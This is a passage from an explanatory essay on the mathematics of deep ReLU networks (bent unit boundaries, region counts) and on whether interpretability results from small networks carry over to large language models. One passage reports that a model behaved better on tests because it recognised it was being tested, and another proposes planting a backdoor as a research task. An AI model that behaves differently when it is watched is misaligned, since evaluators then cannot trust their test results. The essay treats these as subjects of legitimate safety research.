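With one hidden layer, a unit's boundary is a straight line or a flat hyperplane. In a deeper layer it can bend. Take a network on the unit square with inputs x and y, two units in the first layer and one in the second:

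A = σ(x − 0.5), B = σ(y), D = σ(B − A − 0.25).

To the left of x = 0.5, A is inactive and D's total is y − 0.25, so D's boundary is the horizontal line y = 0.25. To the right, A is active and D's total is y − 0.25 − (x − 0.5), so the boundary rises along y = x − 0.25 to a height of 0.75 at the right-hand edge.

Huang's general formula, with x now standing for all the inputs together, is

w₂·x + b₂ = w₁·x + b₁ + λ(w·x + b).

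The earlier unit's total is w·x + b. The later unit's total is w₁·x + b₁ where the earlier unit is inactive and w₂·x + b₂ where it is active. λ measures how strongly the earlier unit feeds into the later one. If they are in neighbouring layers, λ is the weight between them, here −1. If they are further apart, λ is found by multiplying the weights along each route that passes only through active units, then adding the products. On the earlier unit's boundary w·x + b is zero, so the two formulas for the later unit's total agree, and the later unit's boundary bends there but stays continuous.

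Bent boundaries were known before Huang's paper. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proved that, apart from exceptional choices of weights, a later unit's boundary lies on a single flat hyperplane within each region made by the earlier layers. Huang adds rules for building such boundaries with a chosen shape. He also notes that one unit can have several separate boundaries, or a closed one. For example, a second-layer unit computing σ(0.3 − |x − 0.5| − |y − 0.5|), with four first-layer units supplying the absolute values, is active only inside a diamond, whereas a first-layer unit is always active on everything to one side of a line.

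Bending also changes the folds in the network's graph. If the network's output is simply D, its folds are as follows.

| Part of a boundary | Change of slope across it | Fold strength |
|---|---|---|
| y = 0.25, left of x = 0.5 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| y = x − 0.25, right of x = 0.5 | (−1, 1) | 1.41 |
| x = 0.5, above y = 0.25 | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| x = 0.5, below y = 0.25 | (0, 0) | 0 |

D's fold gets sharper after the bend, and A's fold stops where it meets D's. The exact test for one hidden layer requires each fold to have the same strength along its whole hyperplane, so the test fails once there is a second layer. Because fold strength can vary along a hyperplane, a second layer can compute functions such as max(0, x₁, x₂).

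It also becomes harder to tell what a weight does. With one hidden layer, a unit's input weights and bias place its fold, and once they are fixed, the output weight sets the fold's strength. Here the weight of −1 from A to D both bends D's boundary and sets the slope of the surface to the right. Changing it to −2 would bend the boundary more but also make the surface steeper. Huang's remedy is to add units to the next layer. Each requirement, such as a particular slope in one region or a particular bend in a later boundary, is one linear equation in the earlier unit's output weights, so three independent requirements need at least three units in the next layer. This helps someone building a network, but someone reading a trained one has to work backwards to find out what each weight does.

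### Huang's deep training runs

Huang applied the theory to two trained networks, each with two inputs and three hidden layers of six ReLU units. He drew the starting weights as in his earlier runs and trained for 5,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.05. One target was (x − 0.6)² + (y − 0.3)², which he had also used in 2024, and the other was a surface made of flat pieces.

Huang's program draws the folds by checking which units are active at points 0.002 apart and marking a fold wherever neighbouring points have different paths. In the first network, one unit in the third layer has a closed, four-sided boundary. Huang arranges this network's folds in five ordered sequences, like the sequences of strips in his one-layer theory, and describes an order for setting the weights to produce them.

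The continuity restriction again removes much of the work. Where an earlier and a later boundary cross, the shapes of the boundaries and three of the flat pieces determine the fourth piece, even if the later boundary bends. At one stage of the construction, choosing the piece next to a first-layer fold also determines four more pieces. For the second network, Huang uses four sequences and the same restriction.

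This explanation covers nearly every labelled region in two small networks, more than most theories of deep networks are meant to explain. But it is a weak test of the theory, because Huang starts from the finished drawing and looks for an order that fits it. He acknowledges that a theorem may not strictly fit a trained network, in which case he generalises or modifies it. He does not print the weights his procedure would produce, so nobody can compare them with the trained ones. An account this flexible might fit many arrangements of folds, including some that training would never reach.

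According to the paper's approximation theorem for deep networks, a network with two inputs and Φ hidden layers can approximate any continuous function on the square, and a grid of ζ regions takes at least 2√ζ + 2Φ − 1 units. For 100 regions and three hidden layers, the minimum is 25 units. The proof takes the approximating function from Lemma 6 of the 2024 paper and the basic count of units from Theorem 10, so it repeats their mistake of relying on an upright grid, which cannot approximate xy. The new version allows the grid lines to bend slightly, but if the bends cause trouble, the proof makes all the folds in the last hidden layer, which restores the upright grid.

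A simpler argument shows that deep networks can still approximate any continuous function on the square. One hidden layer is enough, and further layers can pass its result along unchanged because σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. The mistake is a good argument for starting with small networks. A few lines of arithmetic expose it in the one-layer theory, but in the deep theory a long procedure for moving units between layers obscures it.

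### More regions than anyone can read

Adding layers can quickly multiply the number of regions. The function 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Passing its output through the same two units again gives two peaks, and a third pass gives four. Ten layers of two units therefore make 1,024 straight pieces, whereas one layer of 20 units makes at most 21. Huang proves more generally that if every layer cuts every existing region into at least C parts, then Φ hidden layers give at least C^Φ regions.

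Typical networks do not seem to meet his condition. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that in networks with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the total number of units. To create many regions, a deep unit must switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves along the line. This happens only if its total changes very steeply or its bias falls within a narrow range. The example with 1,024 pieces has steep slopes of 1,024 and −1,024. Random weights rarely produce either property, and gradient descent seems to have difficulty learning them.

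Hanin and Rolnick's second 2019 paper extends the result to more inputs. Under conditions on the weights and biases, it gives a limit on the average number of regions that depends on the number of units but not the number of layers. In a plane, the count is roughly half the square of the number of units. For 60 units in three layers of 20, this is 1,800, compared with 1,831 for a single layer of 60 units whose lines are in general position. Hanin and Rolnick then trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted regions in planes passing through pairs of training images. The count dipped slightly and recovered over 20 passes through the data, and it stayed near its starting level even when the labels were random. No proof guarantees that it will stay there, because training could in principle violate the theorem's conditions.

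This is encouraging for Huang, since it suggests that a typical deep network is no more finely divided than a shallow one with the same number of units. But the full input space of the digit task has 784 dimensions, not two. In that space, a single layer of 60 units in general position makes 2⁶⁰ regions, or about 10¹⁸. A network with three layers of 20 units and ten outputs has 16,750 weights and biases, so a complete list of regions could be tens of trillions of times as long as the list of weights it is meant to explain. Huang's way of drawing folds is also impractical here, because it checks 250,000 points for two inputs and would need about 3 × 10¹³ for five.

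A single region can still be informative. For any one input, the active units determine an exact linear formula for the output, which holds until the input crosses a boundary. If ALVINN had used ReLU units, Pomerleau could have worked out this formula for the picture of the bridge and seen how strongly the steering depended on each pixel. This would have helped him investigate the role of the grass directly, but it would not have shown whether the network steered by grass in other pictures, since those could fall in regions with different formulas.

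To do that, an explanation has to cover many regions at once. In a network with one hidden layer, a list of the folds and their strengths covers every region, although a person may not understand much from it. In the network that adds modulo 113, a simple formula in sines and cosines describes most of the hidden units, and researchers found it without listing any regions. That regularity came from the task, whereas Huang's principles apply to any weights, trained or random. They describe how the pieces fit together but don't show whether the pieces follow a pattern that a person could use.

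### What has carried over to larger models

The clearest practical success is in choosing the learning rate. Suppose that every hidden unit has an activity of 1, the error is 1 and the learning rate is 0.001. One step of gradient descent then changes each output weight by 0.001, so the output changes by 0.1 with 100 hidden units and by 1 with 1,000. A learning rate that suits a narrow network may therefore be far too large for a wide one.

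The maximal update parameterization corrects for this by specifying how the starting weights and learning rates change with the number of units in a layer. Simon and colleagues show results for transformers trained on Wikipedia text, in which the best learning rate fell as the networks became wider under the standard settings but hardly changed under the corrected ones. A developer can then find a good learning rate on a narrow model, which takes less compute to train, and use it for a wide one. The theory behind the method describes infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why it works so well at practical widths. The method gives developers useful control over large training runs, but it does not let them choose the function or mechanism that results.

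Results about step size and the curvature of the loss partly carry over to larger networks. Simon and colleagues report that, for several training methods that use the whole data set at every step, a smooth descent with a penalty on curvature closely predicts the full course of training in realistic networks. Results linking low curvature to the learned function carry over less well, because neural shattering can occur when there are many inputs. Simon and colleagues list the relation between curvature and what a network learns among their open questions.

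The theory of lazy training has a similar record. It is exact for suitably scaled infinitely wide networks, but it often overestimates how many examples networks need because it leaves out most of what hidden units learn. It may be more useful for fine-tuning (the further training of a finished language model), which recent studies suggest is nearly lazy.

Some mechanisms have also turned up in larger models. Induction heads, which continue repeated phrases, are easiest to study in language models with two layers of attention. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic looked for them in models of many sizes and proposed that they account for much of a model's ability to use earlier words to better predict later ones. They tested this in small models with only attention layers by altering the models. For larger models with feedforward layers, their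 evidence was mainly that induction heads and this ability appeared at the same time during training. Induction heads therefore seem to exist in large models too, but their importance there is less certain.

Trigonometry is more surprising in ordinary addition, which does not wrap around as modular addition does. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), studied three medium-sized language models. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for size, and proposed that the models add numbers with a version of the clock method. Knowing what small networks do probably helped, since circles are not an obvious thing to look for in a language model. But researchers who expect a particular mechanism may mistake something similar for it, so the interventions on the helix are stronger evidence than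 its shape.

Sparse autoencoders show that a method can look promising on a tiny model and later disappoint. These small networks carry out sparse dictionary learning, the search for patterns of activity described earlier. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) used one to find readable patterns in a language model with a single layer. Neel Nanda, who led the work on addition modulo 113, and his team at Google DeepMind then spent much of 2024 on the method. They recount in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it still ran properly on leading models. But their prediction that classifiers built from readable patterns would hold up better on unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false, and results on removing knowledge from models were similarly poor.

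### Objections and replies

Some behaviour cannot occur in the simplest networks. An induction circuit needs two attention layers, and in Li and colleagues' bracket experiments, the nesting rule appeared only in transformers with more than one layer. Someone who studied only networks with one hidden layer would have missed both.

A defender of small networks can answer that research should start with the smallest network that shows the behaviour, which may have two attention layers instead of one hidden layer. This works for induction and nesting, but it means giving up the idea that one architecture is the basic component of all the others. Huang replies that feedforward layers also occur inside larger architectures such as transformers, so understanding them is necessary anyway. That is true, but in transformers those layers receive hundreds or thousands of inputs from attention heads,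 while the networks in his experiments had two inputs. Neither reply addresses behaviour that appears only in very large models.

Large models may also resemble one another more than they resemble small ones. Simon and colleagues describe evidence that the internal activity of different models becomes more similar as they grow and improve, even between image models and text models. If this is right, a result from one large model has a good chance of applying to other large models. The evidence is disputed, however, because the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

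Tractable problems may also take up the time of people who could be working on the systems that matter. Nanda's team describe a version of this in their own work on sparse autoencoders, where they measured progress by how accurately a few patterns could reconstruct a model's activity. The scores improved, but they could not say what an improvement meant, or how small the error had to be before they understood anything. Counting regions or assigning folds to sequences could take up years of work in the same way.

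Simon and colleagues agree that building up to language models will be slow. They argue that theories of individual parts are useful in the meantime, citing the rules for scaling learning rates and methods for tracing a model's output to particular training examples. Their argument is convincing for theories about training, which already have such uses, but less convincing for a unit-by-unit account like Huang's, which so far has no comparable application to a large model.

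*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that years of reverse-engineering mechanisms have failed to give insight into how AI systems behave, and blames a flawed founding assumption. An alternative is to work from the top down, starting with a behaviour or concept and looking for broad patterns of activity that accompany it. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) sees a rapidly growing number of successes in the field, but notes that reactions to it range from scepticism to dismissal.

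Nanda's team have largely stopped pursuing reverse-engineering, though they have not rejected it. They consider a near-complete account of a large network far out of reach, and now choose problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. They measure progress with "proxy tasks", concrete tasks on which success would be real evidence of progress towards the larger goal.

Their main example is Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to know the circuit that produced the pattern, and no study of a one-layer network would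 have revealed the problem in time for the release.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to the team's post, criticises judging research mainly by such measures. It describes the study of mechanisms as a long-term bet on understanding neural networks, with benefits that nobody can specify in advance. This may well be right, but unspecified benefits are hard to weigh against a method that has already repaired a test.

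The quick methods rest on assumptions that researchers can test in small networks. Subtracting a pattern assumes that a concept corresponds to one direction in a network's activity. Simon and colleagues list this among several core assumptions whose limits a theory of learning could establish. It can fail in the two-unit network for cats, cars and trees, where a picture with a cat and a car produces the tree pattern, (1, 1). Subtracting that pattern leaves (0, 0), which removes the cat and the car even though the picture had no tree. This example does not show how often the failure occurs in a large model, but it gives researchers a reason to test the subtraction on inputs that combine several concepts.

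### Evidence that could settle the question

The learning-rate results suggest a convincing test. A researcher finds the best learning rate on a narrow network, predicts that it will also suit a wide one, and then tries other rates on the wide network to see whether any is better. Because the researcher makes the prediction first, the results on the wide network can show that it is wrong.

A researcher could describe a circuit in a small model and predict, before examining a larger one, which parts the larger model should contain, what deleting them should do and which inputs should cause mistakes. Claims about mechanisms rarely face a test this strict. The prediction about long lists that Gao and colleagues drew from a sparse model comes close, since it also held for ordinary models of similar ability. Repeating this with much larger models, and publishing the failures along with the successes,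 would show how often findings from small models apply to larger ones.

The comparison should also include a second group of researchers who have the same time and computing power but work only on the large model. If they find the mechanism just as quickly, the small network was unnecessary, even if it contains the same mechanism. A suitable task would be finding a fault, such as a backdoor, that someone else had planted in the large model. This task would also allow a direct comparison with top-down methods.

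The most informative experiment for Huang's theory would enlarge the network from 18 hidden units to 60 and then to several hundred, with more than two inputs. If every new region needs another step in the explanation, the explanation will soon be longer than the list of weights. If a few principles still cover most regions, that will be evidence that the theory extends to larger networks, which two small drawings cannot provide. The theory should also predict, before training, which arrangements of folds will appear across many random starts.

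Some tests of whether an approach can explain large networks require only small ones. For example, ARC aims to match random testing on the AlgZoo networks without running them on samples. If researchers still cannot do this after a sustained effort, the same approach would probably not explain a model with billions of weights. Success would not show that the approach works on larger models, because it might depend on features that only small networks have.
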